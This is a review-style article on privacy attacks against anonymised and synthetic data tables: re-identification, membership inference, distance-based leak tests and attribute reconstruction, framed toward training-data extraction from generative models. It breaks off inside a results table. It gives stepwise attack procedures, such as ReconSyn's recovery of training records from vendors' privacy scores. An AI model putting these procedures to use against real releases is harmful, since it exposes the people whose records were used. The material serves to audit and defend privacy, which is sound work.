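# Whether re-identification risk in anonymised and synthetic tables carries over to training-data extraction from large generative models

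## Anonymised tables, synthetic tables and generative models: what is released and what can leak

Hospitals, statistical offices and schools hold records about people and often want outsiders to analyse them without learning whose they are. For a long time the usual method was to publish the table with the names removed and some values made less precise. A newer method is to fit a statistical model to the real table and publish artificial rows drawn from that model. Large generative models, which produce text or images on request, pose a similar privacy risk. Companies train them on huge collections of documents and pictures, some about private individuals, and a trained model can sometimes output pieces of that material.

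### De-identified tables and how they failed

Removing names, addresses and phone numbers leaves columns such as age, sex and postcode. These are quasi-identifiers, attributes that an attacker may already know and that help to single a person out. Latanya Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from 1990 census summaries that 87% of the US population were probably unique on ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. The figure fell to 18% with county in place of ZIP code. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the count on the 2000 census and got 63%.

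Re-identification means linking a record in a released dataset to the person it describes. In her best-known case, Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars and compared it with supposedly anonymous medical data on state employees. She reports in *k-Anonymity* (2002) that six voters shared Governor William Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, is more sceptical and describes the match as only "purportedly" achieved through the voter list. A voter list omits everyone who has not registered, so an unlisted resident may share the same birth date, sex and ZIP code.

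Data holders have long used suppression and swapping to make linking harder. Suppression deletes values or whole records whose combination of quasi-identifiers is too rare. Swapping exchanges values between records. *SoK* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) describes a version in which the data holder sorts the table by one column, cuts it into blocks, shuffles chosen columns within each block and releases the other columns unchanged.

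The US Census Bureau swapped households' geographic identifiers in its 2010 census and then published more than 150 billion counts, many for blocks with a handful of residents. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct individual records that fitted all the counts. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, they could verify from published data alone that every record matched the bureau's swapped file. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), such a reconstruction is not in itself a disclosure, because the records have no names attached and still contain the swaps. Abowd and colleagues therefore also tested re-identification, and inferred the true race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from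 the most common answer on their block with 95% accuracy. Guessing the most common answer would have been wrong for all of these people, which counts against critics' claim that the attack is no better than guessing.

k-anonymity replaces case-by-case judgement with a rule. A table satisfies it if every combination of quasi-identifier values that appears in the table appears in at least k rows. To get there the data holder coarsens values, for instance by cutting "02138" to "0213*" or a birth date to a year, and suppresses what still stands out. An attacker who knows a target's quasi-identifiers then faces at least k candidate rows.

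Hiding a person among several matching rows may not protect them. *ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, gives the example of a 4-anonymous hospital table and a 31-year-old man whose neighbour knows his age and ZIP code. Four rows match him and all four list cancer, so the neighbour learns his diagnosis without identifying his row.

The rule also assumes, as Sweeney stated, that the data holder can tell which attributes an attacker might find elsewhere. The Netflix Prize dataset, with about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, shows how that assumption can fail. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) scored every record by its fit to a few ratings the attacker might know, gave rare films more weight, and accepted the best match only if it scored well above the second-best. Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with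 dates accurate to within 14 days, were enough to single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. They also compared a few dozen public profiles on the film site IMDb with the data and found two very strong matches, which they present as a proof of concept. Netflix had never k-anonymised the data, so the study did not defeat k-anonymity itself, but it showed that in data with thousands of columns any column can be a quasi-identifier, and coarsening all of them would leave little worth publishing.

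In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) attacked a release from the online course platform EdX that Harvard and MIT specialists had prepared to comply with US student-privacy law. This addressed the possible objection that experts had not properly prepared the data in earlier attacks on k-anonymity. The specialists had aimed for 5-anonymity on each of 17 sets of quasi-identifiers separately, but the same columns taken together made 33,925 of 476,532 students unique. Using a LinkedIn subscription that cost $119.95, Cohen looked for 135 especially distinctive students and matched only three, with an estimated confidence of 90–95%; all three had enrolled in a course and not finished it. Gaps in the students' own data limited the attack more than k-anonymity did. Cohen also proved that some k-anonymous tables leak even when the data holder treats every column as a quasi-identifier.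 If the software blanks out only what it must, two blanked cells in matching rows must have held different values, because it would have left identical values in place.

### Fitting a generator and predicting the next token

Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) review this history in *Anonymization* and favour newer techniques, including synthetic data, provided that someone audits them with real attacks. A synthetic data generator is a model fitted to real records that produces artificial ones. MST, which won a 2018 contest held by the US standards agency NIST, first finds the pairs of columns that are most informative about each other and links all the columns through the strongest pairs. It then counts how often each combination of values occurs in a linked pair and adds random noise to the counts. To make a new row, it might draw an age band, then draw a diagnosis with the frequency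 that the noisy counts give for that age band, and continue along the links. Other generators are neural networks, such as diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added to real rows and then turn pure noise into new rows. Many image generators work on the same principle.

A synthetic row is not a real person's record, so there is no true name to attach to it. But the generator has learned from real rows, and a flexible generator may produce a near-copy, an output that differs only trivially from a training record.

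A language model also learns a distribution and draws from it, in this case over text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

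Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that passages in the training data become more probable. "Paris" gets a high probability after "the capital of France is" because that fact appears in thousands of documents. A diagnosis might get a high probability after the opening of a hospital letter because that one letter was in the training data. A high probability alone is not enough to tell whether it came from many documents or from one.

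### One patient, four attacks

Ilse Brandt is an invented patient, born on 14 May 1961, with postcode 4021. She was admitted to hospital on 3 March 2024 with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and treated with prednisolone. These facts appear in a row of the hospital's table and in a discharge letter. In each attack below, the attacker has a released table or model.

| Attack | What the attacker knows at the start | What the attacker has at the end |
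|---|---|---|
| Re-identification | Brandt's birth date, sex and postcode | The row that describes her |
| Membership inference | Her complete record | A yes or no: was it in the training data? |
| Reconstruction | Her birth date, sex and postcode | A guess at her diagnosis and treatment |
| Extraction | Perhaps the letter's first words, perhaps nothing | The text of the letter, verbatim or nearly so |

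In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record learns only whether it is in the dataset. That can do harm when being in the dataset is itself revealing, as with the patients of a drug clinic. Reconstruction, which many papers call attribute inference, yields more, but a correct guess does not prove a leak about Brandt in particular. If most patients of her age and sex in the table had sarcoidosis, an attacker could guess that she had it too, even if the hospital had left her out.

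Memorisation means that a model holds information about a specific training record beyond what the general population would explain. It is a property of the model, and extraction is the act of getting the memorised record out. Researchers detect memorisation with a matched comparison, running the same test on training records and on similar records the model never saw. If an attack infers the right diagnosis for 60 of 100 patients in the training data and 55 of 100 similar patients outside it, the memorisation gap is five percentage points. Golob and colleagues apply this comparison to reconstruction from tables. The comparison is also needed for text, because a model can complete "discharged in stable condition" without having memorised anybody's letter.

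### Scoring a yes/no attack

A membership attack usually scores each record and flags it as a member if the score is above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, summarises the attack's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

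An average of this kind can hide the people most at risk. Suppose an attack recognises 1% of members with certainty and guesses on everyone else. Its AUC is 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yet at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it catches about 1.1% of members, eleven times as many as guessing would. An average can also make an attack look more effective than it is at low false-positive rates. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) tests a common attack that flags records on which the model's error is low. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack caught no members.

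Low false-positive rates matter because non-members usually far outnumber members. An attacker who screens a million people for 1,000 members at a false-positive rate of 3% gets about 30,000 false alarms. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* therefore recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. *LeakBoost* (2026), a later attack paper, treats the full AUC only as a supplement to such figures. Golob and colleagues still score membership attacks on synthetic tables by AUC, so figures from the two literatures may not measure the same thing.

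### Differential privacy

All the attacks so far depend on what the attacker happens to know. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change the distribution of what is released, whatever the attacker knows. Let M be the randomised procedure that produces the release, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible releases,

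Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing Brandt's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely as before. Epsilon is the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, at ε = 1 about 2.7, and at ε = 10 about 22,000. Many practical methods satisfy a relaxed version that adds a small term δ to the right-hand side. Developers obtain the guarantee by adding calibrated noise to a table's counts or during a model's training.

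The formula directly limits membership inference. If S is the set of releases on which the attacker answers "member", the left-hand probability is the true-positive rate and the right-hand probability is the false-positive rate, so the true-positive rate cannot exceed e^ε times the false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than 0.27% of members. With ε = 10 and the same false-positive rate, the cap is above 100% and so does not limit the attack.

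An attack can fail even when epsilon is large. Golob and colleagues put the 2020 US census at ε ≈ 19.61, which corresponds to a factor of more than 300 million, and call the worst-case guarantee at large budgets nearly vacuous. Yet Abowd and colleagues found that the 2020 system, which the bureau built on differential privacy after the 2010 failure, defeats reconstruction-based attacks. Because the formal guarantee is so weak at that budget, the system's actual protection has to be measured.

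The "one record" in the definition is the privacy unit, and it need not be a person. If Brandt has four admissions in four rows, a guarantee of ε per row gives her a guarantee of only 4ε across all four. For text, the unit may be a single sequence of tokens, even if many other sequences mention her.

### What the attacker holds

A de-identified table consists of real rows with some values missing, coarsened or moved, and the publisher cannot take it back. A synthetic table contains only artificial rows. Golob and colleagues study an attacker who has those rows and the target's quasi-identifiers, but not the generator. An attacker with query access to a model can choose the inputs and collect as many outputs as the provider allows, sometimes with token probabilities, but the provider can filter and log the exchange. An attacker with the weights can run the model without those limits, compute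 the probability of any passage and retrain the model.

Anyone with a tabular generator's weights can query it, and anyone who can query it can make synthetic tables, but someone who has only one synthetic table can do neither. A differential privacy guarantee that covers the weights also covers everything the model outputs, but a guarantee proved only for one published table does not extend to the generator that produced it. Using a language model to re-identify people in some other dataset is a different risk, because the model's own training data need not leak.

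The main experiments of Golob and colleagues use tables of 1,000 to 10,000 rows, with fixed columns and one row per record. The text used to train a large language model has no fixed columns, and one person's details may be spread across many documents or repeated in hundreds. An attack that recovers Brandt's diagnosis from a synthetic table, an AUC measured on that table and an epsilon stated for one of its rows are exact results about tables. How much can a developer infer from them about a model trained on Brandt's discharge letter?

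## Membership inference against synthetic tables

Suppose a hospital fits a generator to 1,000 real admissions, publishes 1,000 synthetic rows and keeps everything else private. An attacker who has Ilse Brandt's complete record wants to know whether it was among the 1,000 real ones. None of the published rows is hers, so the attacker has to work out how a table made with her record would differ from one made without it.

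### Training generators with and without the record

One way is to make many tables of both kinds and compare them. For this the attacker needs reference data, meaning real records of similar patients from another source, and has to know which generator the hospital used. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker draws many training tables of 1,000 records from the reference data and puts Brandt's record into half of them.
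2. On each table the attacker trains a generator of the hospital's type. These generators are the reference models.
3. Each reference model produces synthetic tables, which the attacker labels "with Brandt" or "without Brandt".
4. The attacker boils each synthetic table down to a list of numbers, its features, such as the average of every column.
5. The attacker fits a classifier that predicts the label from the features.
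6. The attacker computes the same features for the hospital's published table and runs the classifier on them.

The classifier works only for Brandt. To test another patient, the attacker has to train a new set of reference models.

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, used this attack to test whether synthetic tables protect people better than older methods do. They trained generators on tables of 1,000 records, some of them from Texas hospital discharges, and gave the attacker 10,000 reference records and ten reference models. The targets were five records chosen at random and five outliers chosen by hand. They tried summary statistics, a histogram of each column, and the correlations between columns as features for the attack. They measured "privacy gain", which compares the attacker's success on the synthetic table with success on the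 raw one. A gain near 0 means that a record is about as exposed as it would be if the raw table were published.

The gain varied greatly between records, and Stadler and colleagues could not predict which records a generator would protect. In tests of PrivBayes and PATE-GAN, which are nominally differentially private, two of the five outliers had a gain below 0.1. This was partly because the software took each column's range and list of categories from the real data. Setting these in advance raised the gain considerably, but not to the level the guarantee required. Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data either leaves people open to inference or loses its usefulness, and offers no better trade-off than traditional anonymisation.

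Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, reviewed the code for Stadler and colleagues' experiment and objected to its design. The five outliers had extreme hospital bills. The small random samples that served as "without" tables contained no such bills, so the classifier only had to detect whether any outlier was present. When Sarmin and colleagues added a different outlier to the "without" tables during testing, the classifier often misidentified it as the target, and the false-positive rate rose. Which design is fairer depends on whether the attacker is sure that no other patient had a bill of that size. If so, the attacker faces the easier task that Stadler and colleagues set, and otherwise the harder one.

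Sarmin and colleagues also attribute the apparent breach of differential privacy to this design, because the tables with and without the target follow different distributions. This argument is unconvincing because the definition of differential privacy covers every pair of tables that differ in one record, however extreme that record is. An attack that beats the bound therefore points to a fault in the software or to sampling error. Their objection to the comparison with k-anonymity is stronger. Stadler and colleagues capped extreme values before k-anonymising the data but gave the generators uncapped data. When both methods used capped data, Sarmin and colleagues found that the synthetic tables offered the better trade-off.

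Later attacks use features that fit the target more closely. *Achilles' Heels* (Meeus, Guépin and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack by Houssiau and colleagues that counts how many synthetic rows match the target on various subsets of columns. For Brandt, these counts might be the number of women with sarcoidosis or the number of patients in postcode 4021 on prednisolone. The attack consistently beat the alternatives in the paper's experiments.

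### Comparing densities

An attacker who does not know the generator, or cannot afford to train it many times, can look at the synthetic table directly. A generator that has fitted its training records too closely will produce too many rows near them. How many is too many depends on how common such records are in the population. DOMIAS, the attack that van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023) propose in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, therefore scores a candidate record x by a ratio:

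score(x) = p_S(x) / p_R(x)

Here p_S(x) is the density of synthetic rows around x, and p_R(x) is the density of reference rows there. Several earlier attacks used only the numerator.

As an invented example, take Brandt and an ordinary patient of her age with high blood pressure. The attacker has 1,000 synthetic rows and 10,000 reference rows, and counts a row as similar if it agrees closely with the candidate on every column. (Real attacks use smooth density estimates in place of counts.)

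| | Ordinary patient | Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Similar rows among 1,000 synthetic | 40 (4.0%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Similar rows among 10,000 reference | 380 (3.8%) | 2 (0.02%) |
| Density ratio | 1.05 | 15 |

An attacker who looked only at the synthetic rows would judge the ordinary patient more likely than Brandt to be a member. The ratio ranks Brandt higher, because the population accounts for nearly all of the 40 rows around the ordinary patient but almost none of the three around Brandt. The ordinary patient may have been in the training data too. If her record had produced three more synthetic rows like it, her ratio would have risen only from 1.05 to 1.13, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

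Brandt's ratio of 15 is less reliable than it looks. With one similar reference row instead of two, it would be 30, and with none the attacker could not compute it. The three synthetic rows might also stem from another patient like her. If 0.02% of the population resembles her, a training table of 1,000 people has about an 18% chance of containing at least one such person, even if Brandt is not in it. Sarmin and colleagues raised this difficulty about outliers.

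Van Breugel and colleagues found the same pattern in a private dataset of about 40,000 heart-failure patients. DOMIAS did much better on a small group taking a particular blood-pressure drug than on patients overall. Most older attacks missed this extra risk, so a hospital relying on them would have underestimated the risk to this group.

Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, argue that DOMIAS tests the wrong hypothesis. It checks whether the synthetic data is unusually dense at x, when the attacker wants to know whether x influenced the synthetic data. Their attack, Gen-LRA, adds the candidate to the reference data and measures how much more probable this makes the k synthetic rows nearest to it:

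score(x) = Σ [log p_R+x(s) − log p_R(s)], summed over the k nearest synthetic rows s

With the counts above and k = 10, adding Brandt to the reference data raises the share of similar rows from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,001, a factor of about 1.5. The logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.405. This increase applies to three nearby synthetic rows, and the other seven contribute almost nothing, so her score is about 1.22. Adding the ordinary patient raises the share only from 380 in 10,000 to 381 in 10,001. This smaller increase applies to all ten of her nearest rows, but her score is only 0.025.

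Summing over several neighbours helps when the generator reproduces memorised records inexactly. In a simulation with 500 training records and 40 columns, Ward and colleagues made half of the synthetic rows by adding noise to training records. With little noise, DOMIAS, Gen-LRA and an attack based on the distance to the closest synthetic row all reached an AUC of about 0.69. With moderate noise, no single synthetic row was a reliable copy of a training record, and Gen-LRA with ten neighbours still performed well while the AUC of the other two attacks fell sharply. With heavy noise, no attack did better than guessing.

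### How well the attacks do on real tables

Against real generators the average success is modest. Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synth-MIA*, present a software library with 13 attacks, none of which needs to know the generator. They tested nine generators on 48 public datasets and kept the result of whichever attack did best on each synthetic table. The averages for four of the generators were:

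| Generator | AUC | True positives at 0.1% false positives | True positives at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATE-GAN (ε = 1) | 0.536 | 2.8% | 14.8% |
| Tab-DDPM (diffusion) | 0.548 | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| TabSyn (diffusion) | 0.569 | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| RealTabFormer (writes rows as text) | 0.594 | 5.4% | 22.4% |
| Guessing | 0.5 | 0.1% | 10% |

The generators that made the most useful and realistic tables also leaked the most. Tables with fewer training records tended to leak more, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.24).

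Luck may explain some of the results in the column for 0.1% false positives, where attacks appear to pick out a few per cent of members almost without error. For a dataset of 500 rows, the benchmark's split leaves about 50 non-members to test on. An attack that assigned scores at random would catch about 2% of members, on average, before its first false alarm, and the best of 13 attacks would tend to catch more. The PATE-GAN result is another reason for doubt, because 2.8% is about ten times what ε = 1 allows at that false-positive rate. *Synth-MIA* treats PATE-GAN's results as a sign that differential privacy can fail in practice. Either a faulty implementation or a small-sample effect could explain the excess, and the averages are not enough to tell which.

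No single attack performs best on every table. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC on 38.6% of the 1,525 synthetic tables in its own paper but on only 25.4% of those in *Synth-MIA*. A data holder who runs one attack and finds nothing has therefore learned little, which is the main argument for running many. Attacks are harder in practice than in the benchmark, because a real attacker doesn't know the true members and so can't tell which attack did best or where to set the threshold.

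The MIDST challenge, held at the SaTML conference in 2025, asked outside teams to attack tables generated by diffusion models. *MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came second in the track for several linked tables, where attackers saw only the synthetic data. The attack hides one column of the candidate record at a time and predicts it from the other columns, using a model trained on the synthetic table. If the generator memorised the record, these predictions should be unusually accurate. A classifier built with reference models then uses the pattern of errors to predict whether the record was in the generator's training data.

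This entry caught 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 10%, twice what guessing would achieve. That is clear evidence of a leak, but the attack is much less useful for identifying members, since screening a million people would produce almost 100,000 false alarms. German and colleagues call the method model-agnostic, but their attacker trains reference models with the same architecture as the target.

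### Finding the vulnerable records, and the cost of looking

A data holder could find the patients most at risk by attacking every record with reference models, but this is slow. Meeus and colleagues needed 1.5 to 6 hours of computing per record. At 6 hours each, testing every row of a 1,000-row table would take 250 days. Researchers have therefore attacked only a handful of records, selected by rules of thumb such as choosing those with a rare value in one column.

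Meeus and colleagues replace the rule of thumb with a score that the data holder can compute before running any attack:

V_k(x) = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours in the real table

The distance runs from 0 for identical records to 1 and combines categories, such as sex, with numbers, such as age. The data holder ranks all records by V_k and attacks the highest-ranked ones, which have no close neighbours to obscure them. Across two datasets and two generators, the same attack scored an AUC 7.2 percentage points higher on these records than on records chosen by earlier methods. A second attack, built on different principles, gained 5.2 points. Earlier studies may well have understated the risk to the most exposed people because they tested less vulnerable records. When Meeus and colleagues set a differentially private generator to ε = 1, the attacks failed even on the highest-ranked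 records.

A high V_k does not prove a leak, so the data holder still has to run the attack. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, offer a less demanding test. They work for Aindo, which sells a synthetic data generator, so they have an interest in tests that are practical for companies to run. They point out that Meeus and colleagues used 75,000 records to study tables of 1,000. One DOMIAS experiment needed 22 times as many records as it trained on. A hospital with 10,000 records would have to hold back most of them and test a generator trained on the rest.

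ReMIA trains the generator twice, on two overlapping tables of real records. The hospital might put 6,000 of its records into both tables and add 2,000 different ones to each, so that each generator learns from 8,000. The hospital then trains a classifier to tell the first synthetic table from the second, and tests it on the 4,000 real records that were in only one training table. If the classifier assigns them to the right table more often than chance, the synthetic rows carry traces of individual records. Scassola and colleagues report that the classifier's performance on these records tracks the success of strong reference-model attacks.

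ReMIA achieves this saving with an unrealistic setup, since no outsider would have two synthetic tables and a list of people whose records are known to have been used to generate exactly one of them. It is useful to a data holder choosing between generators, but its AUC is not the probability that an attacker could identify Brandt as a member.

The computation required also limits how much of this carries over to large language and image models. The reference-model attack can require training thousands of generators for one target, which is feasible for a table of 1,000 rows but not for a model that takes weeks to train. Density ratios need much less computation, but simple density estimates work poorly on records with very many dimensions. Ward and colleagues tested Gen-LRA on tables with up to about 100 columns after encoding and expect to need a different estimator beyond that. Van Breugel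 and colleagues made a preliminary attempt on face images. As the training set grew, the AUC of their attacks fell to almost 0.5, as it had on tables.

### One person in several tables

Every test so far treats one row as one person, but hospital databases are rarely organised that way. Brandt might have one row in a table of patients, four in a table of admissions and sixty in a table of laboratory results, linked by a patient number. Most of her individual laboratory results look like thousands of others, but she may be the only patient with that combination of four admissions, certain dates and a long run of particular tests.

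Ward (2026) shows in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* that attacks on single tables systematically underestimate how much a synthetic release of linked tables leaks about a person. Ward's attack, MT-MIA, represents each person as a small graph of linked rows. A neural network designed for graphs condenses each one into a list of numbers, and the attacker compares these lists instead of individual rows. The attack needs only the synthetic database, not access to the generator.

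In these experiments, ClavaDDPM, a diffusion model for linked tables, leaked through different parts of the database depending on the dataset. Ward describes a weakest-link effect, in which one leaky part is enough to expose a person. RealTabFormer, the leakiest generator in *Synth-MIA*, leaked less than ClavaDDPM here, but it also reproduced the linked data much less faithfully. A hospital cannot show that its patients are safe by testing each table separately, even if every test gives an AUC near 0.5.

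### What the attacker must already have

These attacks may require three things, of which knowledge of the generator is the easiest to do without. Ward and colleagues argue that a realistic test should not assume the attacker has it, since a data holder can decline to say which software it used. This is sensible, but it depends on secrecy, which fails once one employee reveals the software or it appears in a methods appendix. Analysts also have good reasons to ask how the data they are using were made.

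Attackers can do much better when they know how the synthetic table was generated. According to *TAMIS* (2025), the MAMA-MIA attack uses only the statistics that the generator probably selected, such as MST's linked pairs of columns, because those carry traces of the training data. The attacker must know which generator was used and all its settings. *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes* (2024) came out of a competition in which attackers knew the generator, with epsilon between 1 and 1,000. Ward and colleagues accept that anyone checking a differential privacy guarantee should use the strongest attack available, even if it is unrealistic.

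Attackers find it harder to do without reference data, because without it they cannot tell a cluster caused by memorisation from one that exists in the population. Van Breugel and colleagues found that a rough substitute, such as a bell curve based on published summary statistics, worked better than ignoring the population. Reference data from a moderately different population also helped. Guépin and colleagues ran reference-model attacks without real reference data, but Scassola and colleagues note that this made the attack much weaker. A hospital cannot count on attackers lacking such data, because it does not control what other hospitals publish or sell.

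All of these attacks still assume that the attacker has a complete candidate record to score, including the diagnosis. An attacker who has only Brandt's birth date, sex and postcode doesn't have one. The attacker could fill in each possible diagnosis and see which version scores highest, but that would be an attempt at reconstruction rather than membership inference.

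## Near-copies and reconstructed attributes in synthetic tables

Membership attacks with reference models can take hours per record, so before publishing a synthetic table, a hospital will often run a quicker check for near-copies of its patients' records. Even if it finds none, an attacker who knows only a patient's birth date, sex and postcode may still be able to work out that patient's diagnosis from the table.

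### Distance to the closest record

The most common test is distance to closest record, or DCR. For each synthetic row s, software finds the most similar row r in the training table D:

DCR(s) = min d(s, r), over all rows r in D

The distance d usually combines the numerical differences with the number of categories that disagree. A DCR of 0 means that the synthetic row is identical to a real one. Two real patients can also be very alike, so a small distance alone is not suspicious. The data holder therefore withholds some real records from the generator and measures their distances to the training table too. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule, under which the table passes if the 5th percentile of the synthetic rows' distances is at least as large as that of the held-out rows' distances. With 1,000 rows of each kind, this compares roughly the 50th-smallest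 distance in each list.

Vendors often add two related tests. One counts exact copies of real records. The other divides a synthetic row's distance to the closest real record by its distance to the second closest, so that a row very near one isolated patient stands out.

These tests are popular because they don't require training any reference models. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) looked at twelve companies that sell synthetic data. Six offered no differentially private training and based their privacy claims on similarity tests or filters. (Ganev worked at the time for Hazy, one of the other six.) According to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), the European Commission used such metrics to assess synthetic records of cancer patients.

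Researchers also use distance tests. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026), which presents a new generator, reports how often a synthetic row lies closer to the training data than to the test data. The generator in *TabKDE* (2026) learns how far apart real records typically lie and produces rows at similar distances. A table made this way tends to pass a distance test whether or not it leaks, so passing is weak evidence of privacy.

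DCR does respond to wholesale copying. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2025) mixed growing shares of a training table into a set of other real records and treated the mixture as synthetic. Their DCR score rose from about 0 to 1 as the share grew from none to all of the table. When they deliberately overfitted RealTabFormer, the score reached 0.48 to 0.57 on three datasets. Several of the group work for Aindo, one of the twelve vendors, but their result is consistent with that of Yao and colleagues, who say the tests catch the most severe violations but miss nearly everything else.

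### Leaks without near-copies

Yao and colleagues made more than 10,000 synthetic tables from three datasets with three older generators. For each of the nine combinations, they attacked 100 unusual records, training 1,000 reference models per record. In seven combinations, every table passed all three similarity tests. Yet in most combinations the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a sizeable share of the records, and it exceeded 0.8 for some. In one combination where every table had passed, they attacked all 1,000 training records, and the AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

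Diffusion models did no better. All 20 tables from TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM passed the DCR test, but on most of them an attack that used only synthetic output identified more than 5% of members before its first false positive. With 200 members and 200 non-members per table, random scores would identify about 0.5% on average, so chance does not explain the result. The average DCR, which some researchers use to compare generators, was no more informative. For TabDDPM, tables with larger average distances were if anything easier to attack (r = 0.47), though ten tables are too few to establish a trend.

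A synthetic table can leak information about a person without containing a near-copy of their record. The most exposed record belongs to the only person in Adult, an extract of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands". The neural generator CTGAN produced this value in 92% of its tables when the training data included this person, and in none when it didn't. An attacker who sees the value can therefore infer that the person was in the data. The distance test misses this because native country is only one of 15 columns, and the synthetic rows with the Dutch value resemble other people in the other columns.

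This works only if no one else like the target could have been in the table, as with the outliers in Stadler and colleagues' experiment. But distance to closest record (DCR) does not detect even the weaker leak that some Dutch person was in the table.

Reducing all the distances to a percentile can also hide individual copies. In a table of 1,000 rows, a slightly altered copy of Brandt's row could be among the 49 closest while the outcome depends on the 50th. In an extreme two-column example, Ganev and De Cristofaro built a table from imperceptibly altered copies of every outlier in the training data and a great many copies of one harmless row. The table passed all three tests. An exact copy of the held-out records would also pass, even though those records are real people's data.

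### Reconstructing records from the test scores

Some vendors let customers generate as many synthetic tables as they like and show them the privacy test scores for each. Ganev and De Cristofaro found that these scores can reveal who was in the training data. To check for a particular person, an attacker generates a table, notes how many of its records exactly match training records, then adds that person's record and runs the test again. If the number of matches goes up, the person's record was in the training data. The attack runs the test only twice, and it was right every time in their experiments.

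Their larger attack, ReconSyn, does not need a candidate record:

1. The attacker generates a large synthetic sample and finds its sparsely populated regions, where outliers probably lie.
2. The attacker generates more tables, picks out the rows in those regions and submits them for scoring. Padding a row with, say, 100 copies of a common row whose distance is already known reveals the distance of that one row. A distance of 0 means that it is a real training record.
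3. For a near miss, the attacker changes one column at a time. If the distance grows, the old value was correct. If it does not, the attacker tries other values in that column until the distance falls to 0.

ReconSyn recovered 78–100% of the outliers in the training data from tables that had passed the tests, across all the generators and datasets tried. It made no false identifications and queried the generator at most 5,000 times.

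Someone who only downloads a published table could not do this. When the attacker had one synthetic table and one set of scores, the attack found 8–17% of outliers on a small version of Adult, and most of its guesses were wrong. It found none on the larger datasets. Most of the leak came from the scores. ReconSyn recovered about 79% of the training data even with a "generator" that drew every value at random from those in its column. Even with differentially private training at ε = 0.1, the attack still found more than 95% of outliers, because the tests behind the scores compare each new table with the raw training records and so bypass the guarantee.

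Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that if a vendor hid the scores, customers could no longer check its claims, and a bare pass or fail may still reveal approximate matches. ReconSyn is not much of a threat to a hospital that runs the test in private and publishes one table. The evidence from Yao and colleagues matters more to that hospital, because they showed that tables can pass the test and still leak information to an attacker who never sees a score.

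### Inferring the hidden columns

To reconstruct Brandt's diagnosis, an attacker who knows her birth date, sex and postcode trains a classifier on the synthetic rows to predict diagnosis from those quasi-identifiers, then enters hers.

Golob and colleagues compared fourteen such attacks against thirteen generators, including two de-identification methods, on five datasets. The work grew out of a 2025 NIST competition, which they won. They kept its scoring rule, which gives more weight to a correct guess when the value is rare. For one column, the score is the average of the percentages guessed correctly for each value. If 90 of 100 patients have high blood pressure and ten have sarcoidosis, always guessing high blood pressure is right for 90 people but scores only 50, the average of 100% and 0%. The scores below therefore don't show the percentage of people guessed correctly. They come from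 10,000 rows of the Adult dataset, where the attacker knows six demographic columns and guesses the rest.

| Release | Logistic regression | Random forest | CoBP-RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 17.3 | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 16.9 | 38.9 | 40.4 |
| Synthpop (fills in one column at a time) | 16.7 | 28.8 | 30.7 |
| Rank swapping | 15.6 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| MST (ε = 0.1) | 12.3 | 16.0 | 16.1 |

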